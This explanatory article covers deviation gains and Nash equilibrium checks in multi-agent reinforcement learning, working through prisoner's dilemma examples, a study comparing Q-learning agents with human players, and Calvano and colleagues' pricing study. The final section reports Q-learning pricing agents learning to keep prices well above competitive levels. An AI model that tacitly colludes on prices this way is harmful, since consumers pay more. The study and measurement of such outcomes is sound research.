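# Best-response deviation gain: testing whether learned strategies leave an agent a profitable deviation

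## What the deviation gain measures and how it relates to Nash equilibrium

The best-response deviation gain is the most an agent could raise its payoff by changing its own strategy while every other agent keeps its strategy. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use it to test whether the learned strategies are stable, meaning that no agent has a positive gain. Strategies that meet this condition form a Nash equilibrium, the central solution concept of game theory.

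### Agents, strategies and best responses

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several decision-makers, called agents or players, act and the result for each depends on what all of them do. For example, two shops that set prices for the same customers are playing a game. Each agent tries to maximize a number called its payoff, such as profit or points. A strategy, which machine-learning researchers usually call a policy, gives an action, or probabilities for choosing among actions, in every situation the agent can meet. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each agent, such as the pair of pricing rules that two programs have learned against each other.

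Learning agents continually revise their policies, and most also take occasional random actions to find out what those actions earn. To measure a deviation, a tester switches off both the revision and the random actions, which leaves a frozen policy. A frozen policy follows a fixed rule, but that rule can still respond to events. For example, a frozen pricing policy may cut its price after a rival does, if it learned to do so before it was frozen.

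When the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary optimisation problem. A best response is a strategy that maximises its payoff against those policies. There may be several, all with the same payoff. If the game has finitely many strategies, at least one best response involves no randomness, because the payoff of a random mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs of the strategies in it and so cannot exceed the highest of them.

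Write s for the profile, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except agent i, and uᵢ for agent i's expected payoff. The gain of agent i is then

gainᵢ(s) = max over s′ of uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s).

The first term is the payoff of a best response, and the second is the agent's current payoff. The difference is never negative because the agent's current strategy is one of the candidates s′. Some games with infinitely many strategies have no best response, only strategies whose payoffs get closer and closer to an upper limit. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) therefore uses that limit (the supremum) instead of the maximum.

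Economists would call this gain unrealised because the agent could obtain it by changing only its own strategy while its opponents keep theirs, but does not obtain it under the learned profile. The gain is also hypothetical in that, if learning resumed, the other agents might adapt to the deviation and the deviator might not keep the gain.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, call this quantity the "maximal deviation gain", while Martin and Sandholm call it the player's regret. "Regret" also has a second meaning. As *Nash without Numbers* (2026) explains, a learner's regret over many rounds compares what it earned with what the best single strategy would have earned over those same rounds, while the opponents were also changing. Low regret of this kind is weaker evidence of stability than a low deviation gain. Kim and Sandholm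 (2026), in *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization*, point out that it leads average play to a "coarse-correlated equilibrium", which coincides with Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. In other games, an agent can have low regret over its training and still have a positive deviation gain at the end.

### A prisoner's dilemma

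In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

| Agent 1 / agent 2 | Payoffs | Gain of agent 1 | Gain of agent 2 | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
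| Defect / cooperate | 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Defect / defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At mutual cooperation, an agent that switches to defection earns 5 instead of 3, so each agent has a gain of 2. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call the sum of all agents' gains NashConv, which here is 4. The agents cannot collect these 4 points together, because each gain assumes that the other agent keeps cooperating. If both defect at once, each earns 1, which is 2 less than under mutual cooperation. At mutual defection, an agent that switches to cooperation falls from 1 to 0, so defection is already the best response and both gains are 0.

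The stable profile thus gives the two agents 2 points in total, and the unstable one gives them 6. A deviation gain measures the incentive to leave a profile, not how good the profile is for the agents. The gap can be much larger than in the prisoner's dilemma. *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, constructs a game whose Nash equilibrium pays £0 although almost every other option pays more, and the game can be adjusted to make the gap as large as desired.

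A one-round game allows only one kind of deviation. In a repeated game, a strategy covers all the rounds, and researchers use "one-shot deviation" for three different tests. A reported gain therefore means little unless its author states which deviation it counts. The formula above takes the maximum over all available strategies, so it gives the full-policy gain.

### Nash equilibrium and its approximation

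A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can earn more by changing its strategy alone. This holds if and only if every agent's deviation gain is zero. Agent i's gain is the maximum in the formula minus its current payoff uᵢ(s), so it is zero exactly when no alternative strategy would earn the agent more.

Training rarely reduces every agent's deviation gain to exactly zero, so researchers use a tolerance. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, so the smallest ε that qualifies is the largest gain available to any agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most an agent can gain by deviating from mutual cooperation is 2, so mutual cooperation is a 2-Nash equilibrium and a 3-Nash equilibrium, but not a 1.9-Nash equilibrium. Every profile with finite gains is an ε-Nash equilibrium for some ε, so the term is informative only if the reader knows ε and roughly how large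 the game's payoffs are.

Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if the agents may randomise. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. There is no equilibrium without randomising, because for any pair of coins one player would do better by switching. The only equilibrium has both players choosing heads with probability one half. If the first player instead shows heads 60 per cent of the time and the second keeps to one half, both still have an expected payoff of 0, the same as in equilibrium. But the second player could always show tails, win 60 per cent of the rounds and earn an average of 0.2 a round. The second player's deviation gain is therefore 0.2, and the first player's is 0.

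### Why checking is easier than finding

To check a profile, a tester solves a separate optimisation problem for each agent, holding the other agents' strategies fixed. With three agents and ten actions each, the tester only needs to compute the expected payoff of each agent's ten actions against the other two agents' strategies, which makes thirty numbers even if the profile contains mixed strategies. Lanctot and colleagues note that in games with many steps, fixing the other players' strategies turns the environment into a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning, for which many methods exist.

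In a search for an equilibrium, each agent's strategy must be a best response to the others' strategies, so when one agent changes its strategy, the others' may no longer be best responses. Martin and Sandholm give a simple example. One player picks a number x and wants the product xy to be small, while the other picks y and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players keep adjusting their numbers in the direction that improves their own payoff, they circle this point indefinitely without reaching it.

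Complexity theory supports this, except for two-player zero-sum games. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, notes that an algorithm can find an equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows moderately with the size of the game. With more players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero, the problem is PPAD-hard. An equilibrium always exists, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

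Ganzfried's experiments show how much harder it can be to find an exact equilibrium than to check a given profile. He used Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with one card per player and a single round of betting. For three players and a four-card deck, the best exact solver he cites needed 1.1 seconds. With five cards, the same solver had found nothing after eight hours, and he knows of no exact algorithm that succeeds. Checking a profile of the five-card game takes only three linear programs, a routine kind of optimisation. Ganzfried's own algorithm computes a best response for all three players at every step, and he ran it for 20,000 steps. His best variant ended with a largest gain below 0.0001, so he could certify the result as a very good approximate equilibrium.

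Even a single best response may be infeasible to compute when actions are continuous or the game is very large. Testers then train a new agent to approximate it, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes. One profitable deviation, found by any means, proves that a profile is not an equilibrium, and the gain from it is a lower bound on the true deviation gain. Proving that a profile is an equilibrium is harder, because a tester has to rule out every profitable deviation.

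### One profile, several reported numbers

To plot several agents' gains as a single learning curve, researchers combine them in one of three ways, often calling the result "exploitability" whichever they use. Martin and Sandholm define it as the sum of the gains and treat it as another name for NashConv. Fan and Farina use the average over agents, as do Kim and Sandholm, so Tuomas Sandholm co-authored two papers with different definitions about a year apart. Ganzfried uses the largest gain, as do *Nash without Numbers* and *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023).

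| Profile | Sum | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one cooperates | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Matching pennies, 60% heads against 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 agents, each with a gain of 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 agents, one with a gain of 10, the rest with 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

The sum, the average and the largest gain are all zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium. At other profiles they differ, and the difference matters most in the last two rows. Both populations there have the same sum and the same average, although nobody in one has much reason to change strategy and a single agent in the other has a very strong reason. Of the three figures, only the largest gain distinguishes these cases, and only it is the ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

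An author who reports the average gain must convert it before making a claim about ε. Fan and Farina give the rule that if the average gain of n players is ε, the largest gain is at most nε. For two players, that makes the profile a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, as Kim and Sandholm also note. The matching-pennies row, with an average gain of 0.1 and a largest gain of 0.2, reaches this bound. *Preference-CFR* (Ju, Tellier and colleagues, 2025) defines ε as the average gain but then calls the profile an ε-Nash equilibrium with the same ε, which understates the tolerance by up to a factor of two in the two-player games it studies. The paper also reserves the name NashConv for games with more than two players, on the ground that several players may then deviate at once, but each term in its formula changes one player's strategy and holds the others fixed.

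The sum is still useful as a training target because the largest gain is hard to reduce step by step, as the agent that has it keeps changing. Ganzfried tried both targets on five-card Kuhn poker. Minimising the largest gain directly left a largest gain of 0.0236, while minimising the sum left a largest gain of 0.0016, about fifteen times smaller. He trains on the sum and reports the maximum, which seems sensible.

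In an older usage, exploitability describes a single strategy rather than a whole profile. Each player in a two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, and a strategy's exploitability is how far its guaranteed payoff falls below that value. In matching pennies the value is 0 and the 60 per cent strategy guarantees −0.2, so its exploitability is 0.2.

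A measure's name is not a reliable guide to how it is calculated. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) uses "average deviation incentive" instead of NashConv because the phrase is more descriptive, but it doesn't divide by the number of players, so the "average" is a sum. It also adds a bonus to each payoff in proportion to the strategy's entropy (roughly, its unpredictability). With this bonus, a gain of zero no longer indicates a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For example, when the bonus has a weight of 1, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma shows a gain of about 0.31 for each agent, although neither can increase its original payoff by deviating. The practical remedy is to publish each player's gain. Wan (2021), in *Source code for malib.utils.exploitability*, documents a function that does this in a software library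 for multi-agent learning. The function, called "measure_exploitability", returns each player's improvement and the sum, from which a reader can calculate the other measures.

A report must also choose how to scale the gain. At mutual cooperation the gain is 2 points, or 67 per cent of the current payoff of 3. Adding 10 points to every payoff in the game changes no agent's incentives and leaves the raw gain at 2, but the percentage drops to 15 because the current payoff is now 13. Multiplying the original payoffs by 100, as when counting in cents, keeps the percentage at 67 but raises the raw gain to 200. Percentages suit payoffs with a natural zero, such as revenue, but they are undefined when the current payoff is zero, as it is for the lone cooperator and for both players in matching pennies. Dividing the gain by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game gives 2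 out of 5, or 40 per cent, before and after either change, and also works when the current payoff is zero. However, one extreme payoff that hardly ever occurs can make every gain look small on this scale.

### A small gain far from equilibrium

Suppose agent 1 chooses between A, which earns it 1.00, and B, which earns it 0.99, whatever anyone else does. Agent 2 has only one action. It earns 10 if agent 1 chooses A and 0 if agent 1 chooses B.

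At B, agent 1 has a gain of 0.01 and agent 2 has none. The profile is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium, and on a learning curve it would look like nearly perfect convergence. But the game's only Nash equilibrium is A, where agent 2 earns 10. At B, agent 2 is 10 points short of its equilibrium payoff, which is a thousand times the largest gain. This ratio has no upper limit, since replacing the 10 with a million would leave the gains at B unchanged. The deviation gain doesn't include the shortfall because agent 2 cannot remove it by changing its own strategy, and agent 1, which could, would gain only 0.01 by doing so.

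The deviation gain is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Above zero, it measures the strength of agents' incentives to deviate, and the profile's strategies and payoffs may still be far from those of any equilibrium. The common description of such measures as distances therefore calls for caution. Lanctot and colleagues write that NashConv can be interpreted as "a distance from a Nash equilibrium", and Kim and Sandholm describe exploitability as a strategic distance.

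*Nash without Numbers* covers games where agents can rank outcomes but have no numerical payoffs, so it measures distance using the strategies themselves. One version of this distance adds up the probability that an agent puts on actions strictly worse than its best response. At B this sum is 1, the highest possible value. The distance can jump when the opponent's strategy changes only slightly. For example, the first player in matching pennies might always show tails. Against an opponent who shows heads exactly half the time, every strategy is a best response, so the distance is 0. If the opponent moves to 50.1 per cent heads, tails becomes strictly worse than heads and the distance rises to 1, although the player would gain only 0.004 by switching to heads.

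In finite games, a strategy profile close enough to an equilibrium must have small gains, because expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities in the agents' strategies. A gain that is large relative to the game's payoffs therefore means the profile is not close to an equilibrium. A small gain, however, does not show that agents earn roughly their equilibrium payoffs. Showing that requires computing the equilibrium, or at least bounding its payoffs, which is the harder problem that checking the gain avoids.

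## A repeated prisoner's dilemma: three tests that can disagree

When two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, a defection can change what the other agent does in later rounds. A deviation that raises an agent's payoff in the current round may therefore reduce its later payoffs by a larger amount. To compare the immediate gain with the later losses, game theorists add up the agent's payoffs over all rounds using a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. The current round has weight 1, the next has weight δ, the one after that has weight δ², and so on. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the game continues after each round.

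An agent that earns 3 in every round has a long-run payoff of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.6, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 7.5 to each agent. Permanent mutual defection, which earns each agent 1 per round, is worth 2.5.

### Three ways to count a deviation

Suppose two frozen policies have settled into mutual cooperation, and the single-round payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. A "one-shot deviation" by one agent can then refer to any of three quantities.

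- The **stage-game gain** counts the current round only. It is the highest payoff the agent could get in that round, given the other agent's action, minus the payoff it does get.
- The **one-period gain** is the change in the agent's long-run payoff if it takes a different action in one round and then returns to its own learned policy, including whatever that policy prescribes after a deviation.
- The **full-policy gain** is what the agent would add to its long-run payoff by switching to a best response, which may differ from the learned policy in any number of rounds.

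The stage-game gain at mutual cooperation is always 5 − 3 = 2. The other two gains depend on how both policies react to a defection.

If both agents cooperate unconditionally, neither punishes a defection. An agent that defects once earns 5 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 9.5, so its one-period gain is +2. Its best response is to defect in every round, which earns 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5, so its full-policy gain is +5.

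A grim-trigger player cooperates in the first round and afterwards only if both agents cooperated in the round before. When two such players meet, one defection ends cooperation for good. The deviator earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 6.5. Cooperating throughout earns 7.5, so the one-period gain is −1. A longer deviation does no better, because the opponent always defects after the first defection and the agent can then earn at most 1 a round. The agent's best policy is therefore to keep cooperating, which makes the full-policy gain 0.

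The grim-trigger player now faces tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other agent's previous action. If the grim-trigger player defects once and returns to its own policy, it keeps defecting and tit-for-tat copies it, so the one-period gain is again −1. But tit-for-tat resumes cooperation after the other agent cooperates, so an agent that alternates between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.6²) = 7.8125. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) derives the best reply to tit-for-tat for every δ. Under its conditions, alternation is the best reply for these payoffs when δ is between 0.25 and 0.667. The full-policy gain is therefore +0.3125.

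| Agent tested, and its opponent | Stage-game gain | One-period gain | Full-policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator, against another | 5 − 3 = +2 | 9.5 − 7.5 = +2 | 12.5 − 7.5 = +5 |
| Grim trigger, against another | 5 − 3 = +2 | 6.5 − 7.5 = −1 | 7.5 − 7.5 = 0 |
| Grim trigger, against tit-for-tat | 5 − 3 = +2 | 6.5 − 7.5 = −1 | 7.8125 − 7.5 = +0.3125 |

Only the second pair is a Nash equilibrium, yet the stage-game gain is +2 in all three rows. A positive stage-game gain alone therefore doesn't show whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the repeated game. A gain of zero doesn't show this either, because an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat has no better action in the current round but could raise its long-run payoff from 2.5 to 4.6875 by alternating between cooperation and defection.

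A positive one-period gain shows that the learned policies are not a Nash equilibrium if it occurs on path, meaning in a situation that arises when both agents follow their policies. This is because defecting once and then returning to the learned policy is a strategy that earns more than the learned policy. A negative one-period gain shows only that this particular strategy is unprofitable. The second and third pairs both have a one-period gain of −1, but the third still has a profitable deviation. Some pricing algorithms that pass the one-period test also have profitable deviations.

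### The incentive condition

A single defection does not pay if the immediate gain is no larger than the discounted loss from punishment:

immediate gain ≤ δ × (value of continued cooperation − value after the defection).

For two grim-trigger players, this inequality is 2 ≤ 0.6 × (7.5 − 2.5) = 3, and the left side minus the right side is the one-period gain, −1. If T is the payoff from defecting alone, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection, the condition for grim trigger is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), a threshold of 0.5 here. With a lower δ, the agents give too little weight to the future for the threat to deter them.

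The grim-trigger player facing tit-for-tat also satisfies 2 ≤ 3, because its own policy would earn only 2.5 after a defection. But a best response can depart from that policy. By alternating between cooperation and defection, the agent could earn 0.6 × 7.8125 = 4.6875 after its first defection, so the loss from punishment is only 0.6 × (7.5 − 4.6875) = 1.6875. The immediate gain of 2 exceeds this loss by 0.3125, the full-policy gain in the table. The one-period test overstated the loss because it used the agent's own policy after the defection, which prolongs the punishment.

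### The one-shot deviation principle

The grim-trigger player's mistake is off path, in a situation that never arises while both agents cooperate. After defecting once, it would defect forever and earn a discounted total of 2.5. If it instead cooperated for one round and then returned to its policy, it would earn 0 in that round, 5 in the next, when tit-for-tat copies the cooperation and grim trigger defects, and 1 in each round after that. The discounted total would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.36 × 2.5 = 3.9, a gain of 1.4.

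According to the one-shot deviation principle, a policy is optimal in every situation if and only if the agent cannot gain by changing its action for a single period in any situation, including situations that play never reaches. Ray traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming (*More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*). The principle applies to any agent in a game once the other agents' policies are fixed. If every agent's policy passes this test, the policies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response in every situation.

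When policies react only to the previous round, there are four situations to check, one for each combination of the two agents' last actions. Grim trigger against tit-for-tat passes only after mutual cooperation. It could gain 1.0 by a single change after a round in which only it cooperated, and 1.4 after any round in which it defected. These four checks also cover deviations that use a longer memory, because the opponent's action depends only on the previous round.

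Trying longer deviations from mutual cooperation is a poor substitute for the off-path checks. Against tit-for-tat, the best two-round deviation is to defect, then cooperate, before returning to grim trigger. It earns 7.34, less than the 7.5 from mutual cooperation. The shortest profitable deviation takes three rounds. The agent defects once and then cooperates twice, which restores mutual cooperation and earns 5 + 0 + 0.36 × 7.5 = 7.7.

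The same checks give an upper limit on the full-policy gain. Let g be the largest one-step improvement in any situation, or zero if there is none. Take any plan that departs from the learned policy during the next n rounds, and undo the departures one at a time, starting with the last. Undoing the last one costs at most g at the time it happens, which is δⁿ⁻¹g from today's point of view. Undoing the one before costs at most δⁿ⁻²g, and so on back to the first, which costs at most g. Once all of them are gone, the payoff has fallen by no more than g + δg + δ²g + …, so

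full-policy gain ≤ g/(1 − δ).

The limit also holds for plans that depart forever, because payoffs far enough in the future count for almost nothing. If g is zero, the full-policy gain must be zero too, which proves the principle. The argument can fail without discounting. For example, suppose an agent receives 1 if it chooses action a infinitely often and 0 otherwise, and it always chooses b. It gains nothing by changing a single action, but would gain 1 by always choosing a.

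For two unconditional cooperators, g is 2 and the bound is 2/0.4 = 5, which equals the full-policy gain. For grim trigger against tit-for-tat, the bound is 1.4/0.4 = 3.5, about eleven times the true gain on path. The factor 1/(1 − δ) also grows quickly as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.95 it is 20, so the full-policy gain can be large even when one-step improvements are small.

A strategy can be flawed off path without leaving a profitable deviation on path. If δ rises to 0.7, lasting cooperation is worth 10, while alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat is worth 9.80. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat then form a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because the grim-trigger player would still respond badly if it defected by mistake.

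Usui and Ueda applied the stricter test to all sixteen deterministic strategies that react only to the previous round, to find which are best replies to themselves in all four situations. Always defecting passes for every δ, and grim trigger passes if δ exceeds the threshold above. The only other strategy that passes over a range of δ is win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents took the same action in the previous round. It passes if δ > (T − R)/(R − P). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ would have to exceed 1, so win-stay-lose-shift always fails.

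### Q-learning agents and human players

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares the strategies that algorithms and people use in this game. The algorithms used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. After every round, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the payoff it received plus the discounted estimate for the situation it has reached. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, and it does so less often over time.

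An agent earned 50 for defecting alone, 12 for cooperating alone, and 25 when both defected. The reward R for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which makes twelve versions of the game. In each version the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms. Training stopped when neither policy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The researchers then froze the policies and recorded 1,000 more rounds. They also recruited 240 people to play the four versions with the highest values of R and δ, and took human data for the other eight from earlier experiments.

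With the main settings, which let the algorithms remember one round, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms 0.35 per cent. When the algorithms explored at random much more during training, they cooperated slightly more than people at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48.

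People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, including variants with longer memory, made up 83 to 95 per cent of the estimated human strategies in the four new versions. The algorithms hardly ever learned grim trigger. When R was 48 and δ at least 0.9, most learned what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both agents have defected. Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

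The study doesn't test best responses numerically. It classifies strategies by whether they can form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but doesn't report how much an agent could gain by deviating or whether that gain occurs on the path of play. Both can be calculated from the payoffs. The table uses R = 48 and δ = 0.95 and pairs each strategy with itself. The gains shown are after mutual defection for win-shift-lose-shift and always defect, and at mutual cooperation for the other three.

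| Strategy | Share of algorithms | Stage-game gain | One-period gain | Full-policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-shift-lose-shift | 64.2% | +2 | +2 | +20.5 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 9.9% | +2 | −19.9 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 7.1% | +2 | +2 | +40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 6.0% | +2 | −330.3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 3.1% | 0 | −13 | 0 |

Win-shift-lose-shift fails even the one-period test. As Kasberger and colleagues point out, an agent that defects when both are due to cooperate earns 50 instead of R, and two rounds later both are due to cooperate again. Both agents defect in the following round whether or not one of them deviated, so the deviation goes unpunished and is profitable for every δ. The best response is to defect in every round, which earns 2 extra points every second round. That adds 20.5 to a long-run payoff of about 736, or 2.8 per cent. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the same deviation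 would add 16 per cent, and only 7 per cent of the algorithms learned win-shift-lose-shift at those values.

The study reports how often each strategy appeared, but not which strategies were paired. Still, if 64 per cent of agents learned win-shift-lose-shift, at least 28 per cent of the pairs must have consisted of two such agents, and none of those pairs was in Nash equilibrium.

The study puts tit-for-tat in the same category because it does not generally form a subgame-perfect equilibrium either. At these values, two tit-for-tat players who have settled into cooperation are playing best responses to each other. A profitable deviation appears only after a defection, when they take turns defecting. The agent whose turn it is to retaliate expects about 630 but could get 960 by cooperating once instead. Both strategies fail a test for subgame perfection, but only tit-for-tat has zero full-policy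 gain on path.

Win-stay-lose-shift passes both tests when R is 48. Kasberger and colleagues also describe it as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, but this appears to be a mistake. When R is 32, a player who defects once gains 18 points immediately and loses 7 in the next round, after which cooperation resumes. The gain from this one-period deviation is 18 − 7δ, which is positive for every possible δ.

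The learned strategies also depended on how the researchers matched the agents. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared in a variant where agents, in groups of ten, changed partners after each repeated game. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Where cooperation did arise, agents mostly used grim trigger, which is a best reply to itself at those values.

According to Kasberger and colleagues, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) establishes that agents can converge to win-shift-lose-shift, even though they keep estimating long-run payoffs and the strategy has an obvious improvement. They explain that the agent underestimates what it would earn after defecting alone. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, its true long-run payoff after a lone defection is about 724, the same as after mutual cooperation. If its estimate for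 a lone defection is more than 2.1 points below its estimate for mutual cooperation, cooperation looks better than defection. This error can persist because the agent rarely defects alone once random exploration fades. When the researchers kept at least 5 per cent of actions random throughout training, the strategy became less common but did not vanish.

Usui and Ueda found a similar error when only one agent was learning. They trained a Q-learning agent against a frozen grim-trigger player, with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.2. Always defecting would have earned 6.25 and cooperating 5, but the agent learned to cooperate. Because grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection, the agent could defect against a cooperating opponent only once in each run, too rarely to correct its estimate. When the frozen player took the wrong action 1 per cent of the time, cooperation could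 restart and the agent learned to defect. A tester who had used the first agent as a trained exploiter would have reported a gain of zero when the true gain was 1.25.

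## Q-learning pricing agents: the original equilibrium checks

Economists became interested in Q-learning mainly because of pricing. If two firms' programs learn to keep prices high without communicating, competition authorities need to know whether the programs are colluding. Economists usually reserve the term "collusion" for high prices sustained by the threat of punishment, so that neither firm could earn more by undercutting the other. Testing for collusion therefore partly means measuring deviation gains. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms in a simulated market and checked the learned policies for profitable deviations in two ways.

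### The market and the algorithms

Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in every period. Each unit costs 1 to produce. Customers buy from one firm or the other, or buy nothing, according to a logit formula, a standard model of demand in which sales shift smoothly towards the cheaper product. Firm i sells

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

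and earns a profit of (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. If the firms met only once, the Nash equilibrium would have both charging about 1.473 and earning 0.2229 each. Their joint profit is highest when both charge the monopoly price of 1.925, which earns each firm 0.3375, or 51 per cent more.

The algorithms choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They remember only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. Each algorithm's table of long-run profit estimates has 3,375 entries, one Q(s, a) for each price a in each state s. The discount factor δ is 0.95.

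After charging price a in state s, the algorithm observes its profit π and the new state s′, and it changes one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × (highest Q in state s′)].

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the latest evidence. Suppose an entry is 6, the profit is 0.3375 and the highest entry in the new state is 6.2. The expression in brackets is 0.3375 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.2275. With α = 0.15, the value in the main experiment, the entry rises from 6 to about 6.034.

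At first the algorithms choose every price at random. In the main experiment, the probability of a random price is still 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and falls to about 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. They then examined the frozen policies from 1,000 such sessions.

The algorithms had learned to charge well above the competitive price. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, their profits averaged 0.85. In 64 per cent of sessions, each firm settled on a constant price, and in the rest, prices cycled.

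### The gain from undercutting

At the monopoly price, each firm sells 0.365 units. If one firm cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, the first exponential in the demand formula becomes e^1.36 = 3.90 and the second remains e^0.3 = 1.35. The deviating firm therefore sells 3.90/(3.90 + 1.35 + 1) = 0.624 units and earns 0.66 × 0.624 = 0.412. Its profit for the period rises by 22 per cent. With a deeper cut, the firm would sell more units but earn less overall, because its profit on each unit would be smaller. At the competitive price of 1.473, it would earn only 0.368.

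The stage-game gain is thus about 0.074. With the competitive profit as the punishment payoff P, the grim-trigger threshold from the prisoner's dilemma, (T − R)/(T − P), becomes

(0.412 − 0.3375)/(0.412 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues give a threshold of about 40 per cent for their market, which agrees with this calculation. At δ = 0.95, two grim-trigger players could easily sustain the monopoly price, since one cut would cost the deviating firm 31 per cent of its discounted profit. So high prices are possible in equilibrium, but a tester has to examine the learned policies to see whether they form one. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the algorithms never learned grim trigger.

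### The Q-loss

For each session, Calvano and colleagues fixed the rival's final policy and calculated what every price in every state would earn against it. They then compared the best prices with those the algorithm had learned to charge. An algorithm's Q-loss is the percentage of profit it loses by not charging the best price. They count a session as a Nash equilibrium if neither algorithm loses any profit this way in the states that actually occur.

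| Final prices | Share of sessions | In equilibrium on path | Average Q-loss on path | Average profit (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64.3% | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.86 |
| Two-period cycle | 23.8% | 29.4% | 0.2% | 0.85 |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.79 |
| All sessions | 100% | 50.5% | 0.2% | 0.85 |

About half the sessions passed. The rest failed by a small margin, with an average Q-loss of about 0.4 per cent. Often an algorithm had settled on the grid price just above the ideal one instead of the one just below, or the reverse. Longer cycles passed less often, partly because they include more states where an algorithm can make a mistake. Calvano and colleagues conclude that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting the trained algorithms.

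High profits do not reliably indicate that a session is in equilibrium. Sessions in equilibrium averaged 0.854 on the profit scale, compared with 0.849 for all sessions. In a variant where an extra firm entered and left the market at random, fewer than 10 per cent of sessions were in equilibrium, and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. Profits in that variant were lower, at just under 0.6, but still far above the competitive level.

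Over all 225 states, including those that never occur in normal play, the average Q-loss was 1.8 per cent, and the policies very rarely formed a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the algorithms learn by trial and error and seldom visit most states.

How reassuring the on-path figures are depends on which deviation the Q-loss measures. Calvano and colleagues write of best responses to the rival's policy, which suggests the gain from changing the whole policy. But they also write that they obtained the true values from a system of linear equations, and the equations are linear only if the algorithm's own later prices are fixed too. If it could choose the best price in each later period, every equation would contain a maximum. This suggests that the Q-loss is the gain from changing the price for one period, maximised over the 15 prices. *Algorithmic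 Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) interprets it the same way.

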